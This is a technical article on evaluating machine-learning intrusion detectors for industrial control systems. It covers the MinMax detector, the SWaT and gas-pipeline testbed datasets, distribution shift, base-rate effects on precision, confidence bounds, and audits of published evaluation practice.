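# Machine-learning intrusion detection for critical infrastructure: from testbed results to working plants

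## Control systems, detectors and the testbeds they are tested on

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process, such as treating drinking water, generating power or moving gas through a pipeline. Operational technology (OT) is the general name for this hardware and software, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. Many of these systems were once isolated but are now linked to company networks or the internet, which gives attackers a way to reach pumps and valves remotely.

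Intrusion detection means watching a system for signs of an attack and alerting the people who run it. For industrial plants, researchers mostly build intrusion-detection models, or detectors, by machine learning. A program learns from recorded data what normal operation or attacks look like, then judges new data as it arrives. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate these models, counted 130 new detection approaches in 2021 alone. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues noted in *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) that reported detection rates are often above 99%. Those results typically come from recordings made on small research plants, and few of the detectors have gone into service in working plants.

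### A tank and its control loop

A simple control system might manage the tank that holds raw water at the start of a treatment plant. A sensor measures the water level, a motorised valve lets water in, and a pump sends it to the next stage. All three connect to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged industrial computer. The PLC repeatedly reads the level, compares it with limits that an engineer has programmed, and commands the valve and the pump accordingly. It opens the valve if the level falls to 500 mm and closes it when the level reaches 800 mm.

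The water level in the tank changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's floor area. With an area of 1.5 square metres, an inflow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the pump off, the water rises by about 28 mm a minute. Because the level, the valve and the pump constrain one another in this way, a value that breaks the pattern is suspicious.

An operator follows all this on a screen. To update the level, the screen sends the PLC a request over the plant's network, often in Modbus, a protocol from the era of serial cables. The request contains an address in the PLC's memory and a function code, a number that specifies an action such as reading or writing a value. The PLC replies with the raw contents of that address. An ordinary Modbus message contains no proof of who sent it, so anyone who has gained access to the network can read the tank's level, switch off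 the pump, or send the PLC a false measurement. If the false level is constant and low, the PLC keeps the valve open until the tank overflows, and the operator may at first suspect a broken sensor.

Adding encryption and authentication, the obvious remedy, is hard in many plants. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, a doctoral dissertation from Aachen (Wolsing, 2026), explains why. Industrial equipment stays in service for up to 30 years, and much of it has too little processing power for modern cryptography. Some processes need a message and its reply in under a millisecond, which leaves little time for extra computation. Changing the devices can mean stopping the plant and repeating its acceptance tests. Having to type a password can also delay an operator during an emergency.

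Monitoring avoids most of these obstacles, because a detector can read the traffic or the recorded measurements without altering any device. But monitoring alone doesn't prevent attacks, because the detector only raises alerts that somebody has to investigate. Plants could let a detector block suspicious commands automatically, but Lamberts and colleagues warn that blocking industrial traffic may do more harm than the suspected attack.

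Offices have used intrusion detection for decades, mostly with tools that compare activity with a list of known attack signatures. That works because the same malware hits millions of similar computers. An attack on a physical process usually fits one plant, so a signature from elsewhere is of limited use, and the attacker may not need to send anything irregular. Wolsing gives the example of a command to close a dam's flood gate, which is legitimate on most days but dangerous in flood season. The defender does benefit from repetition. Machines communicate on a schedule and tanks fill and empty in cycles, so normal behaviour is easier to model in a water plant than in an office full of people.

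### What detectors watch, and what they learn from

Some detectors monitor network data, the messages that devices exchange. They use features such as a message's source and destination, its length, its function code and the time since the previous message. They can detect an intruder scanning the network for devices, a flood of packets that delays real commands, or a function code that the plant never uses. Other detectors monitor process data, the values of sensors and actuators over time. These catch an attack by its physical effect, such as an inlet valve that is open while the tank is full, regardless of how the attacker got in.

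Each approach misses some attacks because of the data it uses. A scan does not change the water level, so a detector of process data misses it. A well-formed message that reports a false level may get past a detector that checks only addresses and timing. The two approaches overlap, since Modbus messages carry measurements in their payload and a network detector can read those too. A smaller group of detectors monitors the devices, for instance by timing the PLC's program to check whether someone has changed it, though PLCs rarely have much spare capacity for this.

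Detectors also differ in their training data. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Two algorithms common in the literature are the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the two groups of examples. A one-class detector learns from normal operation only and alerts on departures from it. One such detector finds rules that always hold in the normal data, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the level is below the maximum", and raises an alert when one fails.

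Normal data is easy to collect, because a recorder can run while the plant works. Collecting attack data means attacking the plant, which, as Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, would disrupt the infrastructure and might damage it. A one-class detector, which trains only on normal data, may also catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But it depends on complete training data, because a rare but harmless operation missing from the recording, such as the yearly flushing of a filter, will look like an attack.

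### MinMax, a detector simple enough to follow by hand

Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, asked whether the neural networks that dominate the field are necessary, and built several deliberately plain one-class detectors to find out. The plainest, MinMax, treats every sensor and actuator separately. For each one it finds the lowest and the highest value in the normal data. It then widens that band on both sides by half of its width, because measurements are noisy and the training period may not have covered everything the plant does:

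lower limit = min − (max − min)/2

upper limit = max + (max − min)/2

MinMax triggers an alert when any later value falls outside its two limits. Suppose a tank's level stayed between 500 and 800 mm during a week of normal running. MinMax extends that 300 mm range by half its width, 150 mm, on each side, so it alerts below 350 mm and above 950 mm.

Two attacks that researchers staged on a real test plant show what the MinMax rule can and cannot detect. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which the researchers raised a tank's reported level to 1,100 mm. Because this reading indicated too much water, the PLC ran the pump while the true level fell below its low mark. Given enough time, this would empty the tank and damage the pumps. On the example tank, the false reading is 150 mm above the upper limit, so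 MinMax would alert at the first false value.

In the other attack, Goh and colleagues tried to make the tank overflow by switching off the pump and holding the reported level at 700 mm for twelve minutes. A reading of 700 mm is normal, so MinMax does not alert on the example tank. If the valve is open when the attack begins, the real level rises by 28 mm a minute and passes 1,000 mm in the eleventh minute. If the rim is at that height, the tank overflows before the true reading returns and MinMax alerts.

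Wolsing and colleagues designed companions to MinMax for cases of this kind. One limits how fast a value may change, which catches a sudden jump to a false reading but not an attack that begins when the true level happens to be 700 mm. Another limits how long a value may stay the same. They apply it only to signals with ten or fewer distinct values, because a noisy level reading keeps fluctuating. Here, the alert would therefore have to come from the pump staying off too long.

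### Counting hits and misses

Researchers score a detector by running it on a recording in which every sample (one second of process data or one network packet) is labeled "attack" or "normal", then comparing its output with the labels. For example, a recording from the tank might contain 10,000 seconds of data, 500 of them during attacks.

| | Attack under way | Normal running |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alerts | 400 true positives | 95 false positives |
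| Detector stays silent | 100 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives |

A true positive is an attack sample that the detector flags, and a false positive is a normal sample that it flags by mistake. Four measures follow from the counts:

- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 400 / (400 + 95), or 0.81.
- Recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flags: 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.80.
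- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.80.
- The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags: 95 / (95 + 9,405), or 0.01.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A detector with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. Papers also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, which can make a detector look better than it is. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 98%, but one that never alerted would still reach 95%.

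All these numbers depend on a threshold, the level of abnormality at which a detector raises an alert. In MinMax, the margin serves as the threshold. If an engineer narrows it from 150 mm to 30 mm, the limits become 470 and 830 mm. A false reading of 900 mm, which the wider band would have let through, now causes an alert. So does a harmless rise to 835 mm caused by a sluggish valve. Lowering the threshold increases recall but also produces more false positives, and a published F1 score describes the result at only one threshold. A researcher with labelled attacks can try many thresholds and keep the best one, but Wolsing and colleagues stress that a plant without recorded attacks of its own cannot do this.

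MinMax did respectably on the most commonly used water-plant dataset. Wolsing and colleagues measured a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.78, and MinMax caught 23 of the 36 attacks. The twelve more complex detectors whose papers gave enough detail caught 25 on average. MinMax's recall is higher than the share of attacks it caught (64%) because recall counts seconds of attack, so a detector that covers one very long attack gains more than one that spots several short ones. The result also depends on the researchers' openly stated choice to leave out seven of the plant's 51 signals because those signals did not keep to the patterns of the training period. Other papers on the same data make similar exclusions, but someone setting up a detector in a working plant could not know in advance which signals would change.

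### The rigs behind the scores

Few operators share data from their plants, and even fewer would allow attacks on them, so researchers build testbeds, which are small physical or simulated plants where they can stage attacks safely. Two recordings from such testbeds are used repeatedly in the research.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down water treatment plant at iTrust, a research centre of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces five gallons (about 19 litres) of filtered water a minute in six stages. The first stage stores raw water, and the example above is based on its tank. The second tests the water and doses it with chemicals, and the third pushes it through fine membranes. The fourth destroys leftover chlorine with ultraviolet light, the fifth removes inorganic impurities by reverse osmosis, and the sixth stores the finished water. Each stage has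 its own PLC, and a supervisory computer oversees all six.

In December 2015 the iTrust team ran the plant continuously for eleven days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second, which gave 946,722 samples. The tanks started empty, so the first hours of data show them filling; the raw-water tank alone took about five hours to reach its working level. The plant ran undisturbed for the first seven days. During the remaining four, the team intercepted messages between the supervisory computer and the PLCs and altered the values in them. They assumed that the attacker had already broken in, so the recording covers the manipulation of the plant but not the steps leading up to it.

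Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, the figure that most later work uses, whereas iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41. Of the 36, 26 involved a single sensor or actuator in one stage, four involved several in one stage, and six spanned more than one stage. Each attack occurs once. Goh and colleagues say the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, but Wolsing finds that an attack in the data can last several hours. The effects can last longer than the attack itself. After the twelve-minute attack on the raw-water tank, the plant took nearly two hours to settle. iTrust's *Summary of available datasets* lists new SWaT data from February and March 2026, but Wolsing's dissertation, from the same year, still uses the 2015 recording.

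The second rig, the Morris gas pipeline, is much smaller. Named after the researcher Tommy Morris, it is a miniature pipeline in a laboratory at Mississippi State University, with one pressure sensor, two actuators (a pump and a solenoid relief valve), and a controller that keeps the pressure steady over Modbus. Turnipseed's thesis, *A New SCADA Dataset for Intrusion Detection System Research*, introduced the version of the dataset now in use to give researchers a common basis for comparing detectors. ("SCADA" stands for supervisory control and data acquisition, the software that oversees a plant from a central point.) It replaced earlier recordings from the university that, as Goh and colleagues report, contained unintended patterns from which a learning algorithm could easily tell attacks from normal traffic.

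The gas data consists of 274,628 network packets, of which 60,048, or about 22%, belong to attacks. (Wolsing's dissertation gives the total as 214,580, which counts only the normal packets.) In Kus and colleagues' grouping, eleven of the 35 attack types feed false values, such as pressure readings, into the control loop, and twenty send malicious commands that change a device's state, settings or communication. One type overloads a device with invalid messages, and three scan the system to learn what it contains.

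The two recordings suit different kinds of detector. SWaT has a long stretch of undisturbed operation followed by a separate stretch with attacks, which suits one-class detectors of process data because they can train on the first stretch and be tested on the second. The gas data is a single file in which normal and malicious packets alternate, the attacks recur many times, and each packet is labelled. Researchers commonly shuffle it, train a supervised detector on a random 80% and test on the remaining 20%. By Wolsing and colleagues' calculation, this gives the detector about 48,000 attack packets to learn from, far more than an operator could hope to gather from a working plant.

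Three other datasets appear often. WADI, also from iTrust, comes from a model of a city's water distribution network. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page describes sixteen days of data from 123 sensors and actuators, with attacks on the last two days. BATADAL comes from a competition for detection algorithms and contains hourly readings from a simulated water distribution network. HAI connects a boiler, a turbine and a pumped-water system through a power grid simulator to represent power generation and storage.

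All of these testbeds are small or simulated, and the people who built the datasets also created the attacks. An operator cannot simply install a detector that reached an F1 of 0.95 on SWaT, because it learned the levels, flows and timing of one laboratory in Singapore. Wolsing and colleagues give the example of a tank whose highest acceptable level differs from plant to plant, so each plant has to train its own detector. The operator can reuse the method, but can only hope that it will do as well with different pumps, traffic and staff, and against attackers who choose their own methods.

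## What probability theory says about carrying a test result to another plant

A detector's score on a recording estimates how well it will do on new data. The estimate holds if the new data follow the same distribution as the test data, so that each kind of sample appears as often as it did in the test and has the same correct label, and if the test contained enough independent examples to rule out luck. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that a score on held-out data (kept back from training) is no longer a valid estimate once the distribution shifts. An operator who uses a SWaT score to predict performance at a different plant is assuming that no such shift matters.

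### Three ways for the data to change

Let x stand for what the detector receives at one moment, such as the tank's level, the valve's position and the state of the pump. Let y be the true label, attack or normal. P(x) is the probability of each possible x. P(attack) is the base rate, the share of all samples that belong to attacks. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the chance that a sample which looks like x deserves the label y. The full distribution splits up in two equivalent ways:

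P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

Recall is the sum of P(x|attack) over every x the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the sum of P(x|normal) over the same x. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so it can fall sharply between the laboratory and a plant even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a detector and the data it receives in use. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scheme that classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

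In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. Suppose the operator of the example tank installs a stronger pump. With the valve shut, the old pump moved 3 cubic metres an hour and lowered the level by 33 mm a minute. The new one moves 4 cubic metres an hour and lowers it by 44 mm a minute. Falls this fast used to be rare and now occur in every cycle, but they are as harmless as before. A detector that alerts when the level changes faster than a set limit could now alert in every cycle. The example assumes that the old recording contains at least a few falls of 44 mm a minute, because otherwise it provides no basis for labelling them.

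In prior-probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. Attacks account for 22% of the packets in the gas pipeline data, but in a working plant they might fill only one hour a year, even if each attack looks just as it did in the laboratory. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats a change in P(x) as part of this shift, since a smaller share of the samples are attacks. P(y|x) also changes, because an ambiguous reading is more likely to be normal where attacks are rare.

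Concept shift, called concept drift when it develops over time, is a change in P(y|x). Suppose an engineer raises the threshold at which the PLC closes the inlet valve from 800 to 900 mm. A level of 870 mm with the valve open used to mean that something had overridden the controller. Now it occurs every time the tank fills, and a detector trained before the change will keep alerting on it. Lowering the threshold to 700 mm is more dangerous, because an open valve at 780 mm then becomes a sign of trouble that the detector accepts as normal.

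*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists causes of concept drift besides changed process settings, including ageing equipment and degrading sensors. The drift may be sudden, gradual or recurring. Attackers also cause drift, and Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that they choose when it happens, so a defender who waits to measure drift before reacting always reacts late.

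### What a plant can notice without labels

Once a detector is running, the plant has plenty of data but almost no labels, because nobody marks each second as attack or normal. A change in P(x) can still be detected in principle, because this requires no labels. Comparing this month's readings with those from the training period would soon show the new pump's effect as a cluster of steeper falls. The comparison is harder with dozens of signals that depend on one another.

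A change in the base rate leaves a trace in the share of samples that the detector flags. Call that share q. If recall and the false-positive rate are what they were in the test, then

q = recall × P(attack) + false-positive rate × (1 − P(attack))

and the plant can solve for P(attack). For rare attacks this is of little practical use. With a recall of 0.9, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and one hour of attacks a year, q comes to 0.110%. A plant with no attacks at all and a false-positive rate of 0.110% would produce the same figure, and no operator knows the false-positive rate that exactly.

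If P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, unlabelled data cannot reveal the change. For example, a maintenance firm might log in every Monday to adjust a pump. After its contract ends, an intruder with the firm's old password sends the same commands at the same hour. The packets look the same as before, but their correct label has changed from benign to malicious. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) calls this limit mathematical, since no function of x alone can detect a change that leaves P(x) the same. In the paper's simulations of pure concept drift in two domains, every monitoring measure showed exactly zero change.

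The change is easier to detect in the setpoint example, because the tank now spends time at 870 mm and P(x) changes along with P(y|x). Operators can see that something is different but cannot tell from the data whether the difference is harmless. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using simulated data from a steel rolling mill, where a switch to a new product can look much like a failing machine part. A model that adapts to every change may learn to treat a real failure as normal. The paper's method therefore lets the model adapt but shows a human expert how its use of each sensor has changed, and the expert decides whether there is a failure. In security, an attacker who proceeds slowly can also teach a self-adjusting detector to treat the manipulation as normal.

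Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Even someone who knew the labelled test distribution and the new P(x) perfectly could not work out a model's accuracy on the new data without an assumption strong enough to fix the new P(y|x). They also show that the same unlabelled data imply one error rate if the shift is a covariate shift and a different one if the base rate has moved, so no method can be right in both cases. A standard technique reweights the old labelled samples so that those resembling the new data count for more. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this assumes P(y|x) has stayed the same. Reweighting also cannot help with a fall of 44 mm a minute, because the old recording never contained one.

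Collecting more unlabelled data does not solve this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it only makes the estimate of P(x) more exact, and proposes using a labelled sample from the new site instead. The paper studies classifiers that may answer "attack", "normal" or "either". By its formula, such a detector needs at least 86 independent labelled examples of each class for its answers to include the true label for 95% of attacks and 95% of normal samples, with 95% confidence that both hold. With fewer examples of attacks, the method can keep its guarantee only by including "attack" in every answer. A plant can easily label 86 normal samples from different days, but the operator would have to carry out 86 separate attacks on the plant itself, more than twice the number in SWaT.

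### Rare attacks and the arithmetic of false alarms

Even if nothing changes except the base rate, the consequences are severe. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to the question an operator faces when an alert comes in, namely how likely it is to be real. The probability that an alert is real is the detector's precision:

precision = recall × P(attack) / (recall × P(attack) + false-positive rate × P(normal))

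Take a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and change only the share of attack samples.

| | Attacks are 22% of samples | Attacks fill one hour a year |
|---|---|---|
| P(attack) | 0.22 | 0.000114 |
| Precision | 99.6% | 9.3% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Both columns describe the same detector. An alert from it multiplies the odds of an attack by 900, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. In the laboratory recording, the odds of an attack are 22 to 78 before an alert, so an attack is nearly certain after one. In the plant, the odds are 1 to 8,759 before an alert and only about 1 to 10 after it.

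Counting gives the same result. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. At one decision a second, the detector flags 3,240 of the 3,600 seconds of attack. It also flags about 31,500 normal seconds, or some 86 false alerts a day. Raising recall to 1.0 would lift precision from 9.3% to 10.2%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would lift it to 17%. Axelsson concluded from the same pattern that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

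One hour of attacks a year is an assumption, and the share of alerts that are real depends heavily on it. With ten hours of attacks a year, about half of the alerts would be real. In a year without attacks, none would be. Axelsson's base rate was also an estimate, for a small office network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If a detector on that network caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With false alarms on one event in 1,000, about 2% would be.

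Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate. He cites research from power stations, paper mills and steel mills, which suggests that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. A plant can set its detector's threshold by working backwards from the number of false alarms its staff can handle.

Counting 86 false alerts a day overstates the interruptions, because neighbouring seconds are not independent. If a sluggish valve keeps the level above its limit for a minute, the detector produces 60 alerts, but the operator has only one problem to deal with. If false alerts come in runs that last a minute on average, 86 a day amount to between one and two alarms a day, or about 525 a year.

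Clustering reduces the operator's work but does not necessarily improve the odds that an alarm is real, because the 3,240 correctly flagged seconds also merge into fewer alarms. If the hour of attack was a single incident, the operator receives one real alarm among some 526, and precision counted in alarms is 0.2% instead of 9.3%. If it consisted of twelve five-minute attacks, all detected, precision would be about 2%. Precision stays the same only when false and true alerts come in runs of similar length. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and set it aside by treating ten log records as one event. Anyone comparing two published precision figures needs to know whether they are based on seconds, packets or whole incidents.

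### How little a perfect score proves

A test can also mislead because it is short. Suppose a detector catches all 36 of the attacks in SWaT. If its true chance of catching an attack of this kind is r, and the attacks are independent, the probability of 36 successes in a row is r to the power of 36. The lowest r that still gives such a run a 5% chance is the 95% lower bound:

r = 0.05^(1/36) = 0.92

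A detector with a perfect score could therefore still miss one attack in twelve. To support a claim of 99% recall, it would have to catch 299 independent attacks without a miss. Only six of the SWaT attacks spanned more than one stage of the plant, so catching all six supports a claim of no more than 61% recall on attacks of that kind.

Imperfect scores are just as uncertain. MinMax caught 23 of the 36 attacks, which is consistent with a true detection rate between about 48% and 78%. The more complex detectors caught 25 on average, or about 69%, which is well inside that range, so the difference of two attacks is weak evidence that complexity helps.

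Similar reasoning applies to false alarms. If they arrive independently at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT). This chance is 5% when λ = 3.0/T. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where a side effect that appears in none of n patients may still have a true risk of up to 3/n.

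| Test result | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 36 of 36 attacks detected | recall of at least 92% |
| 6 of 6 attacks detected | recall of at least 61% |
| No false alarm in 7 days | at most 3 a week |
| No false alarm in 30 days | at most 3 a month |
| No false alarm in 365 days | at most 3 a year |

One false alarm in 30 days would raise the upper bound from 0.10 to 0.16 a day.

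When a condition is rare enough, even a false-positive rate close to zero can make most positive results false. In *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) consider a disease that affects one person in 250,000. If a test's false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is real. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, they calculate that only 4.9% are. A trial with 13,000 healthy people could not reliably distinguish these two tests. By the rule of three, a trial of that size with no false positives is still consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 13,000, at which fewer than 2% of positive results would be real.

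All these bounds assume that the test samples are independent draws from the conditions of future use. Reliability engineers call those conditions the operational profile, which is the set of situations a system meets and how often each occurs. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes changes to the profile as a major challenge for every safety argument based on past use. A plant's profile changes with the seasons. A test over thirty quiet days in May includes neither the yearly flushing of a filter nor a winter storm, and no formula can extend its bound to those conditions.

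Independence fails as well, and a large sample can hide this. The gas pipeline data contain 60,048 attack packets, but they come from only 35 types of attack, repeated many times. Catching thousands of packets of one type is little evidence that a detector will catch a type missing from the data. The same problem arises in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), which concerns software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. Salako and Muhammad concede that independence is approximate at best, since one decision affects the next.

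Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that logs that record errors without distinguishing false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A plant's records are even less complete, because it can count false alarms by investigating each one but learns of a missed attack only if someone discovers it another way. A year of operation can therefore provide a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but almost no basis for estimating recall.

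The assumption is weakest for attacks, because nobody draws them at random. The 36 attacks in SWaT reflect what one research team thought of in 2015. A recall of 92% could mean that the detector has an 8% chance of missing any given attack, or that it always misses one kind of attack, which made up 8% of those tested. In the second case, recall would be zero against an intruder who used only that kind.

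### Sommer and Paxson's argument and the industrial reply

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators hardly used machine learning to find attacks when it had succeeded at recommending products and reading handwriting. They argued that intrusion detection is a harder kind of task, and three of their reasons apply directly to plants.

Machine learning is good at finding what resembles known examples. A program that reads handwritten digits, for instance, has trained on thousands of examples of each digit. In intrusion detection, machine learning is meant to find attacks that nobody has recorded, so there are no examples from which to estimate P(x|attack). A one-class detector doesn't need examples of attacks, but it works well only if its training data cover all of normal operation, which is the "closed world" in the paper's title.

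Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation, where a shop loses very little by suggesting the wrong title. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson cite Axelsson's calculation, which shows that when attacks are rare, even a small error rate makes most alarms false.

Finally, normal traffic on an ordinary network varies widely in data volume, connection length and mix of applications, over both seconds and hours. Harmless anomalies are common, so an anomaly detector has a high false-positive rate.

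The premises reinforce one another. The need to find new attacks leads the designer towards a one-class detector, diversity makes that detector produce many false positives, and the consequences of errors make those false positives intolerable. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow task and to understand what the detector's output means to the person who has to act on it. They did not conclude that learning was useless for security.

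Advocates of industrial detectors reply that a plant differs from an ordinary network because its messages are scheduled and its cycles repeat. Kus and colleagues give the standard argument that attacks are likely to stand out against this regular background, which makes the industrial setting uniquely suitable for anomaly detection.

Only measurements in working plants can show whether plants really are that regular. If they are, the reply answers the point about diversity, because fewer harmless oddities mean a lower false-positive rate, and precision depends most on that rate. The reply also weakens the point about known examples, at least for one-class detectors. A few weeks of data may cover nearly everything a repetitive process does, which would make the closed world a fair approximation. The reply does not help supervised detectors, because their difficulty is the attacks missing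 from their training data, not the variety of normal traffic. Kus and colleagues themselves doubt that detectors trained on a random mix of normal and attack traffic learn more than the signatures of those attacks. They also note that detectors trained only on normal data have generally had more false positives and found fewer attacks, which casts some doubt on the claim that regularity makes normal behaviour easy to learn.

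A false alarm that leads an operator to stop a process is still more expensive than one that sends an analyst to read a log. Plants may also see far fewer attacks than an office. Axelsson's example has two intrusions and one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of the alarms are real. A plant with one attack a year and the same rate of false alarms would have 365 false alarms for each real one. Regularity would have to reduce the plant's false alarms several hundredfold before two-thirds of its alarms were real.

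Two treatment works can each repeat the same cycle every day while their cycles have nothing in common, so a low false-positive rate in one is no evidence of a low rate in the other. Regularity also helps only against attacks that break the pattern. When the iTrust team held the reported tank level at 700 mm, every reading was one the plant produces on an ordinary day.

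## Audits of published evaluations: datasets, labels and scores

Even in a fair test, catching all 36 attacks in SWaT proves little about how well a detector would work at other plants. Several research groups have checked whether published tests are fair by counting the datasets and measures that papers use, rescoring existing detectors, and looking for faults in the recordings and their labels.

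### What researchers test on

Lamberts and colleagues searched four literature databases in December 2022 and kept 609 papers published up to 2021 that propose a detector for industrial systems. The papers used 1.3 datasets on average, and 509 of them used just one. Only a third used a public dataset. SWaT and the Morris gas data appear in 20.4% of the papers, or about three-fifths of those with public data.

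A second dataset adds more if it comes from a different kind of plant, but only seven papers combined public datasets from two sources. The network datasets also cover few protocols, and most research on network traffic uses Modbus, which has about 10% of the industrial network market.

Lamberts and colleagues also found that the papers used 186 performance measures and variants, although accuracy, precision, recall and F1 made up 59% of all uses. Of the 354 papers that reported at least one of these four, only 82 reported them all. Recall was the most common, yet only 57% of the papers that reported it also reported precision. A detector that raises an alert every second has a recall of 1.0, so recall alone cannot show whether a detector is usable. Another 157 papers described their results only in words, for instance by listing the attacks that the detector found.

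Few papers compare a new detector with earlier ones. Papers made 0.5 such comparisons on average, although an average of six earlier papers had used the same dataset and measure. Papers on the gas data made an average of 1.7 comparisons out of a possible 16.1. Only 21 of the 609 papers clearly pointed to their source code, so running an older detector on new data usually means rebuilding it from its description.

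Researchers' habits were already changing by 2021, the last year of the survey, when public datasets made up 54.7% of those used. Lamberts and colleagues did not examine the private datasets, some of which may come from working plants. They also counted possible comparisons without considering whether the two papers assume the same kind of attacker.

### What the public datasets contain

Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, audited 83 datasets drawn from 18 publications dated 2019 to 2026, 16 of them surveys. They found that 85.5% of the datasets include attacks that disrupt the control of a process, such as blocking a controller's messages. Only 8.4% include an attack that crosses from the office network to the plant, as an outside intruder might have to do. They classed 15.7% of the datasets as recorded in real operations.

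The 83 datasets include many that have little to do with plants. Some contain traffic from household devices, and one is KDD Cup 99, an old benchmark for ordinary computer networks. The paper's table lists 29 as datasets of industrial control systems. Counting only those 29 changes some of the figures.

| | All 83 datasets | The 29 industrial datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Include disruption of control | 71 (85.5%) | 26 (90%) |
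| Include a cross-stage attack | 7 (8.4%) | 3 (10%) |
| Recorded in real operations | 13 (15.7%) | 2 (7%) |

The focus on disruption is therefore just as strong among the industrial datasets. Although 13 datasets come from real operations, none records an attack on an operating plant. Nine contain traffic from internet-connected devices, and the other four are logs from buildings and energy management with no attacks.

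The 8.4% also looks too high. The seven cross-stage datasets include SWaT, whose recording omits the break-in, and the simulated water network BATADAL. Neither includes an intruder moving through an office network. A detector tested on them might recognise a manipulated pump, but the test cannot show whether it would notice the earlier break-in.

Kampourakis and colleagues also found that none of the 18 publications reports a streaming evaluation, in which the detector receives the data in order and has to keep up, as it would in a plant. Seven handle the split between training and test data adequately, and two give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

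These counts cover only what the surveys reported, so they would miss a streaming test that appeared in an original paper but not in the surveys. Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions carry over into their results, which also exclude any dataset the surveys missed. They also say that they used judgement to sort datasets with incomplete documentation, and that their percentages describe these 83 datasets, not all that exist.

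### One ten-second attack, four scores

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of data. Suppose two detectors are run on a recording that contains a single ten-second attack. A flickering detector flags one second of the attack and two isolated seconds of normal operation. A steady detector sounds its alarm from the third second of the attack until four seconds after the attack ends, so it flags eight attack seconds and four normal ones.

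When each second is scored separately, the flickering detector has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/10 and an F1 of 0.15. The steady detector has a precision of 8/12, a recall of 8/10 and an F1 of 0.73.

Point adjustment changes the detector's output before scoring. If the detector flags at least one second of an attack, the scorer marks every second of that attack as flagged. False alerts stay as they are. The flickering detector now has ten true positives and two false positives, for an F1 of 0.91. The steady detector has ten and four, for an F1 of 0.83, so the worse detector gets the higher score.

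*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning behind point adjustment, a procedure that dates from 2018. A single alert during an incident is enough for staff to act, so a detector should not be penalised for missing the seconds that follow. This is sensible for recall, but point adjustment also inflates precision. If a detector flags one second of a ten-second incident by chance, all ten seconds count as true positives, while each false alert still counts only once.

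Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, recommend a composite F1 for cases where one warning per attack is enough. It combines the share of attacks detected with ordinary per-second precision. Both detectors found the only attack, so their recall is 1.0. The flickering detector has a precision of 1/3 and a composite F1 of 0.50, while the steady one has a precision of 8/12 and a composite F1 of 0.80.

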